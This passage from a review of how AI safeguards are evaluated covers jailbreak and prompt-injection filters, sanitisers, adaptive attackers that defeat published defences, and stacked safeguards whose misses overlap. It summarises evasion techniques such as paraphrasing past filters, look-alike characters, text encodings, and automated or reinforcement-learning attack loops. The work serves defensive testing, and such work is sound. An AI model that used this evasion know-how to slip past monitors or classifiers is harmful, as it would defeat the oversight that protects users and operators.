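| All | 6 of 60: 10% (5–20%) | 5 of 300: 2% (1–4%) | 0.004 |

The block rate fell in two categories and could not fall in the other three, where the filter had blocked none of the originals. The evidence within each category is weak because the filter had blocked only four originals in one and two in the other. A standard correction for testing five categories would require a p-value below 0.01, and neither category meets that. The test also treats all the paraphrases as independent, although each original has five. And because Gemini was instructed to avoid trigger words, a filter that looks for trigger words was almost certain to do worse. The study is a good demonstration of how a phrase filter fails, but it provides little evidence about how far a trained classifier's catch rate would fall.

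The low rate on the originals may be the more useful result. In a separate run with 17 fixed attacks, the same filter stopped all eight of the jailbreaks and attempts to extract hidden instructions. On a broader set, it caught about a fifth of the original jailbreaks and a twentieth of the paraphrased ones. A developer could have reported any of these figures as the catch rate for jailbreaks.

Maiorano also describes a mistake that other testers could easily make. An early run gave block rates of 98–100% for two other sets of defences. Both included a limit of five requests per second, and the test sent its requests in a burst, so the server rejected nearly all of them for arriving too fast. When Maiorano slowed the test down, the defence made up only of spending and speed limits blocked 0% of the originals and 0% of the paraphrases. Maiorano takes the lack of a drop as a sign that such limits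 resist rewording. A speed limit does work the same way whatever the wording, but this result doesn't support the point, because a block rate that starts at 0% can't drop.

Another run put a real Gemini model behind the filter and produced exactly the same block rates. The test counted a block only when the reply contained the filter's own refusal phrase or an error code. If Gemini refused in different words, the test recorded a success for the attacker, so the result can't show how much Gemini's own training would have helped.

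Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases for whether they kept the attacker's intent. Even if all 15 did, up to about 18% of the full set could have lost it, by the calculation used for a test with no misses. A paraphrase that is no longer a harmful request should get through, but it would count as a miss in this test.

### Sanitisers and attacks they were not written for

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) kept the test attacks away from the defence more strictly. It studied Laya, an open model that writes no text. Laya receives a text, a question and a list of named options, and gives each option a probability. A company could use such a model to sort support tickets, with software acting on the choice before anyone reads the ticket. A customer can then try prompt injection by adding a sentence to the ticket that pushes the model towards the option they want.

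The test used 566 synthetic items. For the injected sentences, attack success is the share of items on which the model selects the attacker's option, counting only items it answers correctly without an attack. Khan and P sorted their attacks into build families, which they could use when designing defences, and held-out families, which they could not. They used only the build families to write a sanitiser, a program that strips suspicious characters and sentences from the text before the model receives it. They recorded a digital fingerprint of the sanitiser's code before they had any results on the held-out attacks.

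On a version of Laya that Khan and P had fine-tuned for the task, the sanitiser cut the success rate of the build families' injected sentences from 22.9% to 6.5%, a 72% reduction. For held-out sentences, the rate fell from 36.8% to 27.0%, a reduction of only 27%. Khan and P also wrote a broader sanitiser with the full list of attack families in mind, which cut the success rate of held-out sentences to 15.5%. Held-out tricks with invisible and look-alike characters had made the model lose 34.9% of its right answers. The broader sanitiser reduced that loss to 1.5%, compared with 23.7% for the frozen sanitiser. A developer who writes rules while knowing the test attacks will report a loss close to the 1.5%, but a new trick is likely to do more damage.

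Training did better than rules against new wording. Khan and P trained another version of Laya on examples that contained build attacks, and a control version on the same number of extra examples without them. Held-out sentences succeeded 33.4% of the time against the control and 3.4% against the attack-trained version. Training on just one family of injected sentences helped almost as much, so the model had probably learned that the sentences all name an option, rather than learning their exact phrases. The training helped much less when the attack took a different form, lowering the loss against held-out character tricks by only about 3 points, from roughly 35%.

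All these figures are averages over fixed strings. Khan and P also calculated what happens if an attacker can try several held-out strings on each item and keep whichever works best. The table shows attack success in percent.

| Defence | Average string | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of all 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 23.2 | 53.9 | 65.3 | 87.0 |
| With the frozen sanitiser | 18.1 | 48.6 | 60.1 | 84.2 |
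| With the broader sanitiser | 13.3 | 31.0 | 38.6 | 54.0 |
| Model trained on all build families | 5.3 | 15.0 | 26.2 | 57.9 |

With the frozen sanitiser in place, an average string succeeds on 18% of items, but an attacker who tries all 34 strings on each item succeeds on 84%. Without the sanitiser that figure is 87%, so the sanitiser hardly matters against such an attacker. If every string had an independent 18.1% chance on every item, trying all 34 would succeed 99.9% of the time. The actual figure is lower because some items resist nearly every string, but an attacker with a few dozen phrasings still succeeds on most items. The model trained on attacks looks strong against an average string, yet at least one of the 34 succeeds on more than half the items.

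The calculation assumes that the attacker can see which string worked, so it gives an upper limit for someone choosing among these 34. An attacker who learned from the failures and wrote new strings could do better. The percentages probably won't carry over to other systems, because the items are synthetic, the same two people wrote the attacks and the defences, and Laya is a small model with a narrow task.

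### When rewording weakens the attack

Rewording can also backfire. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard that checks each request in two stages. It first compares the request with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and blocks close matches. It then compares the rest with summaries of jailbreak strategies from 30 research papers.

The team took 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small model chosen partly for its weak built-in protection. GPT-4o-mini replaced words in each prompt with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, trying to make it different enough from known jailbreak prompts to pass the first stage. This worked for 232 prompts (16.1%). Only 48 of those (3.3% of the total) also passed the second stage, and 20 (1.4%) got the model to misbehave. Before the rewording, 6.9% of the prompts had passed both stages and 4.9% had got the model to misbehave.

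Fewer paraphrases than originals passed the input checks, and those that passed worked less often. Of the 48 paraphrases that passed, 20 (42%) worked, compared with about 71% of the originals that passed. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be because making a prompt look unfamiliar also removes the cues that made it effective. That is plausible because a jailbreak relies on its phrasing to get the model to comply. Some of the attacks in this set also depend on exact strings found by automated search, and replacing a single word can stop those from working.

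The drop in success limits what Maiorano's block rates can show, since they were measured on a dummy server, which can't be jailbroken. But the drop is weak evidence that the safeguard withstands rewording, because GPT-4o-mini reworded the prompts only to get past the first stage, and nobody selected paraphrases that passed the second stage or still worked on the model. An attacker who tries each original prompt and then its paraphrase will still succeed on at least 4.9% of the prompts, however badly the paraphrases do.

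### Recognising an attack or recognising harm

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) used the BELLS benchmark to vary how harmful a request was and, separately, whether it came plainly or inside a jailbreak. They ran their tests in early 2025 with 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions.

One open-source product, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of the harmful requests that came inside jailbreaks. In nine of eleven categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction, it caught none of the plainly harmful requests that came without a jailbreak. (The paper's summary table seems to have the headings for these two rates swapped, but its results by category make clear which is which.) *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the team's post about the work, adds that most of the specialised products flagged everything inside a jailbreak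 template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, so they had evidently learned what jailbreaks look like.

A reasonable defence of such products is that a jailbreak detector is built to find jailbreaks, and the main model should refuse a plainly harmful request by itself. If so, the 80% measures how often the product spots a familiar disguise. When Mariaccia and colleagues disguised requests with basic text encodings instead, LLM Guard's catch rate fell to zero.

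*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) extended the work to 33 systems and applied the same jailbreak techniques to harmless requests as to harmful ones. The product Lakera Guard flagged 95.3% of the harmful jailbreak prompts, the highest rate of any system. It also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests in jailbreak form, compared with 20.3% of harmless requests in a separate set of plain prompts. The general-purpose model GPT-5.2, when asked whether each prompt was harmful, flagged 90.5% of the harmful jailbreak prompts and 15.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 was therefore much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, despite its lower catch rate.

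How much this matters depends on how many users put ordinary questions inside jailbreaks. Few do, so a company might accept blocking them. The 81.9% therefore doesn't estimate how often Lakera Guard would block ordinary customers, but it does show that most of the tool's 95.3% can't be credited to understanding the request.

General models also miss some disguised requests. When Waibl and colleagues drew the request as a picture made of text characters, the median system caught 11.6% of attempts, and general models did worse than specialised ones. A classifier that fails to decode a request can't detect the harm in it. The newer results are also more favourable to specialised products than the 2025 findings were, since the best of these products now match general models on plainly harmful requests.

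### What a fair test of variants requires

A tester should state how many variants of each original attack were generated, who or what wrote them, and under what instructions. This doesn't require publishing the attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), for example, uses one fixed prompt to restate injection attacks in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and programming. It tests format changes separately because they mainly cause false positives.

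The model used to write test prompts can distort a safeguard's score. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful prompts, some of which another Mistral model had written. After a different model paraphrased those prompts, the score fell to 94%, while other systems' scores barely changed. Waibl and colleagues concluded that the small Mistral model had been responding to the other Mistral model's writing style.

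Evaluators should also break results down by original attack. If a safeguard catches 95% of 300 variants made from 60 originals, the 15 misses could come from three originals or from 15. The catch rate is the same either way, but in the second case an attacker who tries all five variants of each original gets past the safeguard with a quarter of the originals.

Someone then has to check that each variant still has the original harmful goal, preferably without relying on the model that wrote it. Waibl and colleagues left out 74 translations that failed their quality audit after five attempts. Running the variants against the model with the safeguard off would also help by showing which ones still work and are therefore worth blocking.

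The tester also has to withhold whole techniques from training, since withholding individual prompts leaves very similar prompts in the training data. A fingerprint of the finished safeguard, like the one Khan and P recorded, lets outsiders check that nobody adjusted it afterwards. Antivirus testers have similarly frozen a product and tested it on malware that appeared later.

Testers need to report a separate result for each withheld technique, because an average can hide how much the results differ. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that one safeguard caught all 60 attacks of one type outside its training data, all 100 of another and none of 60 of a third, which averages to 73%. The perfect score on the 100 was partly due to a decoding step that the developers had added for that kind of attack, so they had anticipated the technique even though the classifier hadn't been trained on it. A more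 sensitive setting caught all 60 attacks of the third type, but a tester who reports that result also has to give the false positive rate at that setting.

A withheld technique can test a safeguard against unseen attacks only once. When Chang and colleagues started their safeguard with no stored examples and let it add the attacks it had missed, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 prompts. It soon caught nearly all attacks that reuse a fixed template, but did much worse on those that word each prompt afresh. After a developer has trained a safeguard on the attacks it missed, repeating the same test mostly measures memorization. Any new claim about unseen techniques needs a technique that the developer hasn't yet used.

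## Attackers who adapt to the safeguard

Even techniques that a developer withholds from training come from a list completed before the test began. To measure how quickly an adaptive attacker gets past a safeguard, some researchers let the attacker adapt to it during the test and count how many goals the attacker reaches within a set number of attempts.

### Twelve defences retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; later published at USENIX Security), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations adapted their attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the original developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

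The defences fall into four types. Prompting defences add instructions that remind the model of the user's task or tell it to refuse harmful requests. Training defences train the model on examples of known attacks. Filters are separate classifiers that check the model's inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that attackers supposedly can't anticipate. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in simulated workplace and travel tasks, where the team ran that combination. "Reported" marks a figure from a defence's own developers.

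| Type of defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting 28%, Prompt Sandwiching 21% | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign 2% (reported) | MetaSecAlign 96%, Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100% |
| Filters | PIGuard 0%, Protect AI 15%, PromptGuard 26%, Model Armor 28% | PIGuard 71%, Protect AI 90%, PromptGuard 94%, Model Armor 90% |
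| Secret knowledge | MELON 0%, Data Sentinel near 0% (reported) | MELON 89%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |
| No defence | 30% | 100% |

The team tested RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel on benchmarks other than AgentDojo, without its fixed attacks, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

With no defence, the fixed attacks worked 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 28% for Spotlighting and Model Armor is hardly better, even before attackers adapt. On GPT-5 Mini the fixed attacks never worked, either on the undefended model or with any of seven defences added. A developer who tested one of those defences against them on GPT-5 Mini would have measured a perfect score, but the model did equally well without the defence. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini alone, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 75% with PromptGuard.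 Spotlighting and PIGuard therefore gave some protection on this model while others failed, a difference that didn't show up in the fixed-attack results.

The attackers had a good deal of help. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work.

- *Reinforcement learning.* A language model attacked the defended system, saw its output and a score, and learned from the results. It made five attempts per session in 32 sessions for each test case, and it had read the original paper's description of the defence.
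- *Automated search.* Another model kept revising the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Against the filters it also saw their confidence scores, which a commercial service might not reveal.
- *Gradient methods.* One attack on RPO used the target model's internal calculations, which outsiders can only do with open-weight models.
- *People.* More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them that a defence might be running.

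The search rarely used all the queries it was allowed. Against the defended versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 14 and 46, excluding scenarios it never broke. Information about the defence helped, but the search often succeeded without it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full information.

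People did better still. At least one contestant broke each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search broke 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

The contest results also include success rates per submission, but these are a poor guide to a defence's strength. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. A developer could truthfully have said that more than 99% of attempts failed, even though contestants had broken the scenario. With PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The contest rewarded shorter versions of a winning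 prompt, so people who had found one kept submitting more. The rate therefore partly reflects how long they continued, and the filter probably didn't help them.

Adaptive tests can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is, because an automated attacker adapts to the grader as well as to the safeguard. In the StruQ test, an attacker learned to get high scores in a way that was no real evidence against the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

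The twelve broken defences don't prove that every defence will break. The study left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the team's attacks would have been bound to fail in most scenarios. A web page can't add steps to such an agent's plan, but the agent also can't do jobs where the next step depends on what the page says. The results therefore mostly concern defences that have to recognise malicious text or train a model to resist it. For those, a low success rate on fixed attacks was almost useless for predicting how they would fare against attackers who adapt. PIGuard held out best of the filters, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

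### How success grows with attempts

Developers need to know how much a safeguard slows down attackers who adapt to it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *BrowseSafe++* for BrowseSafe-Guard, a small classifier that screens web pages before a browser agent reads them. If the classifier flags a page, the agent receives a notice instead. The team, from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, trained the classifier mainly on prompt injections found on real websites.

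Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the agent and ran the same 1,024 tasks with and without the classifier. On each task the attacker first tried an injection from the team's collection. If that failed, other language models examined what the agent had done and revised the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all.

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections. It is tempting to treat the other 5.47% as the attacker's chance of getting past it on each attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in 64 would be

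1 − 0.9453⁶⁴ ≈ 97.3%

The table compares that model with the success rates that Chen and colleagues measured, in percent.

| Attempts allowed | Without the classifier | With the classifier | Independent attempts at 5.47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.37 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 78.91 | 60.35 | 36.2 |
| 16 | – | 69.63 | 59.3 |
| 64 | 93.55 | 84.18 | 97.3 |

The attacker had succeeded on far more tasks than the model predicts after eight attempts, but on fewer after 64. The first row differs because most injections that pass the classifier then fail to persuade the agent.

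Attempts should not be treated as independent, because 5.47% is a share of pages, not the probability for each attempt. The classifier always gives an unchanged page the same score, so an attacker who sent one blocked page 64 times would be blocked all 64 times, and one whose page had passed could keep using it.

The attacker also learns, and tasks differ in difficulty. These two effects pull in opposite directions, and the measured rates are detailed enough to show both. If a share s₁ of tasks is still unbroken after a attempts and s₂ after b attempts, the average success rate per attempt on the unbroken tasks is

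1 − (s₂/s₁)^(1/(b − a))

With the classifier in place, 98.63% of tasks were unbroken after one attempt and 39.65% after eight, so the attacker broke about 12% of the remaining tasks on each of attempts 2 to 8. The first attempt had succeeded only 1.4% of the time, so feedback made the attacker much more effective. The rate then fell to about 3% for attempts 9 to 16 and 1.4% for attempts 17 to 64, probably because the remaining tasks were harder and had already resisted many revisions, not because the attacker had got worse. No single per-attempt rate could describe both the early and later attempts, and the 94.53% block rate doesn't predict the results in either period.

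The classifier did slow the attacker down. Chen and colleagues report that the mean number of attempts rose from 9.73 to 16.98, counting every failure as 64 attempts. Most of the increase comes from failures, which rose from 66 tasks without the classifier to 162 with it. On the tasks the attacker broke, the mean works out to about 6.0 attempts without the classifier and 8.1 with it. If the team had stopped at 200 attempts instead of 64, the reported means would have been higher and perhaps further apart.

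Two extra attempts take an automated attacker little computing time, but the delay can matter more than that time suggests. A developer who notices the blocked pages can retrain the classifier or close the account, and a less determined attacker may give up. None of this happened in the test, where the classifier stayed the same throughout, so the results show only the effect of the delay when neither side responds to it. The classifier also burdens ordinary users, because it flagged 6.93% of clean pages.

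The classifier's effect depended on the attacker's goal. For goals that required changing the user's files, messages or other data, the classifier cut the success rate after 64 attempts from 82.13% to 66.67%. For goals that required only altering the agent's answer, the rate fell less, from 98.00% to 91.29%. Fourteen attacks succeeded even though the classifier had blocked the page, some because they aimed to disrupt the user's task, which blocking the page can also do.

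The choice of agent mattered more than the classifier. Under the same procedure, attacks succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 without a classifier, a much lower rate than against Flash-Lite with one.

### What the attacker remembers

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separated the value of learning from the value of having more attempts. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate another into actions such as revealing a protected password or approving a paper it should reject. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 battles. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all of them. The defender met each attempt in a new session, as it would if someone kept opening new chats.

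When Jain and colleagues scored only the first round, attackers succeeded against Opus and GPT-5.4 in 0% of battles and against Gemini in 1%. After 15 rounds the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising. (Their ICML abstract gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for the longer test.) Part of this gap is by design, because the team revised scenarios while building the benchmark so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. The results therefore show that a first-round score can miss nearly all the attacks that succeed in a longer test, but not that first attempts generally fail.

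The clearest evidence comes from a smaller experiment on three scenarios. An attacker that had 15 attempts per battle and could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles. An attacker with the same number of attempts but no memory of them won none of 36. A tester who ran only the second attacker could have reported 540 attempts without a success, mostly because that attacker could not learn from its failures.

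Adaptive tests can be weak too. Against the same three defenders, success rates were between 14.3% and 21.0% with Opus as the attacker, and between 2.9% and 6.7% with GPT-5.4. An attacking model may come up with fewer attacks or refuse to take part, and either will make the safeguard look stronger than it is. Pooling the three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many battles.

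Persistence within one conversation can matter as well. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared single requests with longer conversations on 15 models. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the two attack success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points for more than half of the models. Three Amazon models did better in the longer conversations, so a developer has to run both tests rather than add a fixed amount to a single-request score.

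### No successes in 720 runs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks its actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Within three weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in 60% to 80% of runs. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the samples were very small, with three successes in five runs for the main version of the attack, and three and four in five for two others.

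If the 720 runs were independent, the upper confidence bound on the success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario repeat the same attack on the same task, so they tend to fail together. When runs within a scenario have a correlation of r, the 720 are worth about

720 / (1 + 9r)

independent runs. At r = 0.5 that is 131 runs, with an upper bound of 2.3%. At r = 1 it is 72, and the bound is 4.2%, ten times the naive figure. Since no attack succeeded, the results contain nothing from which to estimate r. Scenarios that share a method would lower the effective number further.

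Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The newer models were tested on these same fixed attacks, so the bounds don't cover attackers who adapt to auto mode. The attacks were also too weak to show much about auto mode itself, since Anthropic's latest models let only 0.09% of them through on average with auto mode off.

Rehberger's percentages have the opposite limitation. They measure how reliably one attack works once somebody has found it, not how many such attacks exist or how hard they are to find. So the two results don't contradict each other. The day after Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation. He later called Rehberger one of the most credible researchers in the field.

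### Are these attackers realistic?

A developer might reasonably object that ordinary criminals don't resemble the attackers in these tests. Nasr and colleagues include some of the best-known specialists in breaking such defences. They assume an attacker with a large computing budget, and say they weren't studying how hard each defence is to break. Real attackers pay for computing and may lose their accounts after a few blocked requests, and most lack the skill and patience to continue.

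The injections that Chen and colleagues collected from real websites partly support this objection. Across seven agents, the benchmark's original injections succeeded on only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. If these injections are typical, a filter that blocks familiar attacks stops most of the attacks a browser agent meets today. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling filters useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

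However, the collection may be missing the best attackers. Chen and colleagues found candidate pages with a classifier and a set of text patterns, so an injection that neither could detect could not be included. Attacks also change over the months, even if few attackers revise one while it is running. The collection had 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal at the end of 2025, and 614 by September 2026.

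Skill is also less of a barrier than it was. The attackers in the *BrowseSafe++* and *Adaptive Adversaries* tests were commercially available or open-weight language models inside a program that fed results back to them. Someone has to write that program only once, and whoever finds a successful attack can publish or sell it to people who couldn't have found it. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of attempts without letting the attacker adapt, the sequences worked again on the same model in 67.2% of trials and on a different model in 11.8%. An attacker who has practised elsewhere may therefore need only one or a few attempts on the real target, which gives little warning if the safeguard depends on detecting many failures first.

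How much account bans help depends on the kind of attack. A jailbreaker has to send requests through an account, where the developer can see and count them. If the developer closes an account after three blocked requests, an attacker who is blocked 60 times while searching for a jailbreak uses up 20 accounts. Getting that many accounts is hard if each requires a verified identity or a payment card, but fairly easy if each requires only an email address. Someone planting a prompt injection needs no account with the victim's service. They can practise on their own copy of the agent and then put the finished text on a web page. If they practise through the same developer's service, the developer may notice, but banning the victim's account would make no sense.

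Limits on a session can also help. Jain and colleagues gave the defending models a memory of earlier attempts in three scenarios, and attack success fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. When they rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, it fell further, to 14.8%, so their attacker found no easy way around the memory. The memory helps only while the attacker stays in the session. Claude Code limits the number of blocks. After three in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands approval back to the user. In Anthropic's study, paid testers who approved commands by hand caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, against 89% for auto mode. A user who has just seen several blocks may be more careful than those testers, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

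Nasr and colleagues argue for assuming strong attackers by citing an old principle of cryptography, that a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They add that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips shouldn't count as secure merely because the attack takes resources. This standard seems right for judging a claim that a safeguard is strong, because such a claim covers the attackers people most worry about, and for some harms a single successful attack is enough. But it is too strict for judging whether a safeguard is worth having, since a filter that stops only careless attackers still prevents the harm they would have done.

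A success rate for a stated number of attempts is more useful than a verdict of "broken" or "robust". A company that reliably stops attackers after eight attempts can use the 60.35% success rate for BrowseSafe-Guard, while one that can't stop them should use the 84.18% rate and expect it to keep rising with more attempts. Neither figure includes the time and money spent on the attempts, so testers have to record those separately. A developer that relies on bans can test them by giving adaptive attackers ordinary accounts and applying its usual rules for closing accounts.

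## Several safeguards in a row: shared misses, credit and grading

Developers usually put several safeguards in a row so that a later one can catch what an earlier one misses. Multiplying their miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. In that case, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1%. If both layers miss the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%.

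Most pairs fall somewhere in between. For layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that both miss is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same attacks. For two layers that miss 10% each, the formula gives a combined miss rate of 1% + 9% × φ. At φ = 0.5 the pair misses 5.5%, so the second layer removes only half as many misses as it would if the misses were independent.

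### How much layers overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Some were language models that judged each proposed action, and one was a set of 174 text-matching rules. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block.

Two of the AI reviewers each missed 10.5% of these actions. Multiplying their miss rates predicts that the pair would miss 1.1%, or about six actions, but it missed 29, or 5.2% (φ ≈ 0.43). The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one reviewer together missed only seven actions, or 1.3%, almost exactly what multiplication predicts. Of the roughly 59 actions that one reviewer missed, the second reviewer caught about half and the rules caught nearly 90%, so the rules were the better addition even though they missed more on their own.

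Engineers met the same problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. Yang can't say how much of the reviewers' overlap comes from a shared way of working and how much from some actions being hard for anyone to judge. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure.

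Because layers overlap in what they catch, one layer can improve without improving the stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that had been getting past both the original rules and the AI reviewers. A developer could truthfully have reported a better catch rate for the rule layer, even though the change made no difference to the whole system.

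The near-independence of rules and reviewers may not hold elsewhere. The developers had tuned the rules on part of the test set and patched them after misses on another part. The rules missed 52.9% of actions from areas they didn't target. Also, nobody in the test was trying to beat both layers.

### Seven safeguards under attack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) did use attackers who adapted. The researchers tried to get 100 harmful requests past seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak protection of its own, and repeated each test three times. An automated search tested a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. In a separate test, a language model read the replies and rewrote its prompts, with a median of 24 candidates. The table gives attack success in percent.

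| Safeguard | Automated search | Attacking language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 |
| Guard model, a classifier that reads prompts and answers | 3 | 19 |
| Majority vote over slightly altered copies of the prompt | 65 | 19 |
| Filter for improbable text | 72 | 24 |
| Probe of the model's middle layers | 73 | 21 |
| Filter for odd characters and words | 74 | 24 |
| Probe of the model's early layers | 75 | 21 |
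| Standing instruction to refuse harmful requests | 75 | 7 |

A developer deciding which safeguards to keep would need results against both the automated search and the attacking language model. Against the search, the guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%, the majority vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference. A developer who had only these results would naturally keep the guard model and drop the rest, including the standing instruction, which was the only safeguard that clearly helped against the language model. The language model got past the guard model 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many candidates as the search, and against it the guard model was barely better than no safeguard.

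Alotaibi and Ahmed also calculated φ for each pair of safeguards, based on which of the 100 requests the search got past each one. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65. Two independent runs of the same search with no safeguard present had a φ of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair was clearly above that baseline, so these values are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses. By one calculation, the difficulty of the requests explained 71% of the overlap.

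This result means that the overlap can't be blamed on the particular pairing, but the safeguards still aren't independent, and the attacker benefits from the overlap whatever its cause. Multiplying the six success rates in the first column, without the guard model, would predict that a stack of those six lets through 14% of requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed more accurately predicted 47% by counting the requests on which the search had beaten all six separately. When they attacked the assembled stack, the search succeeded on 57%, compared with 65% against the best of the six safeguards alone.

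So even a prediction that allowed for overlap was too optimistic. One likely reason is that the standing instruction and the majority vote change what the model receives, so the layers behave differently together than they do separately. The prediction for harmless prompts was also too optimistic, as the full seven-layer stack refused 83 of 100, compared with the 60 predicted from the separate tests.

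The experiment used older, small models, and its measure of overlap works poorly when safeguards are strong, because there are too few successful attacks to compare. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the baseline φ varied too much between runs to be useful. But the six-layer stack again let through more requests than predicted, 6.3% instead of 1.3%.

### An input layer and an output check

If layers that work alike miss the same attacks, a developer can try combining layers that work differently. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) applies two measures to the input and one to the output. Spotlighting marks the user's message as data, and a self-reminder adds an instruction to refuse harmful requests. After the model answers, it checks its answer without the surrounding conversation and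 replaces anything it classifies as harmful with a refusal.

On Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed set of 300 attack prompts succeeded 9.7% of the time against this defence, while an attacker with ten attempts per request succeeded on 45.0% of requests. In a random sample of 100 requests, the fixed prompts succeeded on 11 and the attacker with ten attempts on 48. Most of the increase came from repeated attempts, since an attacker who retried without seeing the replies still succeeded on 41. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate against the same defence rose only from 4.0% to 11.7%. The strength of the defence depends on the model because the model checks its own output.

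In the fixed test on Qwen, spotlighting alone left attack success at 20.3%. Adding a second input measure lowered it by about 2 percentage points, to 18.3%, and adding an output check lowered it by almost 9 more, to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that every input measure relies on the model obeying an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text, whereas the output check works on text that no longer contains the attacker's message.

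They also report that on 73% of the requests where the adaptive attacker beat spotlighting, it also beat the self-reminder. Independent failures would have given about 60%, since the self-reminder failed on 60.3% of all requests. The correlation between the two measures' failures (φ) is roughly 0.3. When the team repeated an attack with a different random seed, about a quarter of the requests changed outcome, which implies a φ of 0.4 to 0.5 between two runs against the same system. The two measures' failures do overlap more than independent failures would, but most or all of that overlap could come from some requests being easier to attack than others. The small gain from adding a second input measure is better evidence that the two do the same job.

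Layers depend on each other in a different way when one decides whether the others run, because the others can't catch what it misses. In an earlier version of the defence, a classifier decided which prompts needed protection, to spare harmless users. It cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts, and those accounted for nearly three-quarters of the successful attacks.

Attackers can also exploit the structure of a stack of safeguards. In one test of an open-source pipeline, the attack success rate rose from 0% with standard attacks to 71% when the testers worked through the layers in stages.

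### What filters add to a model

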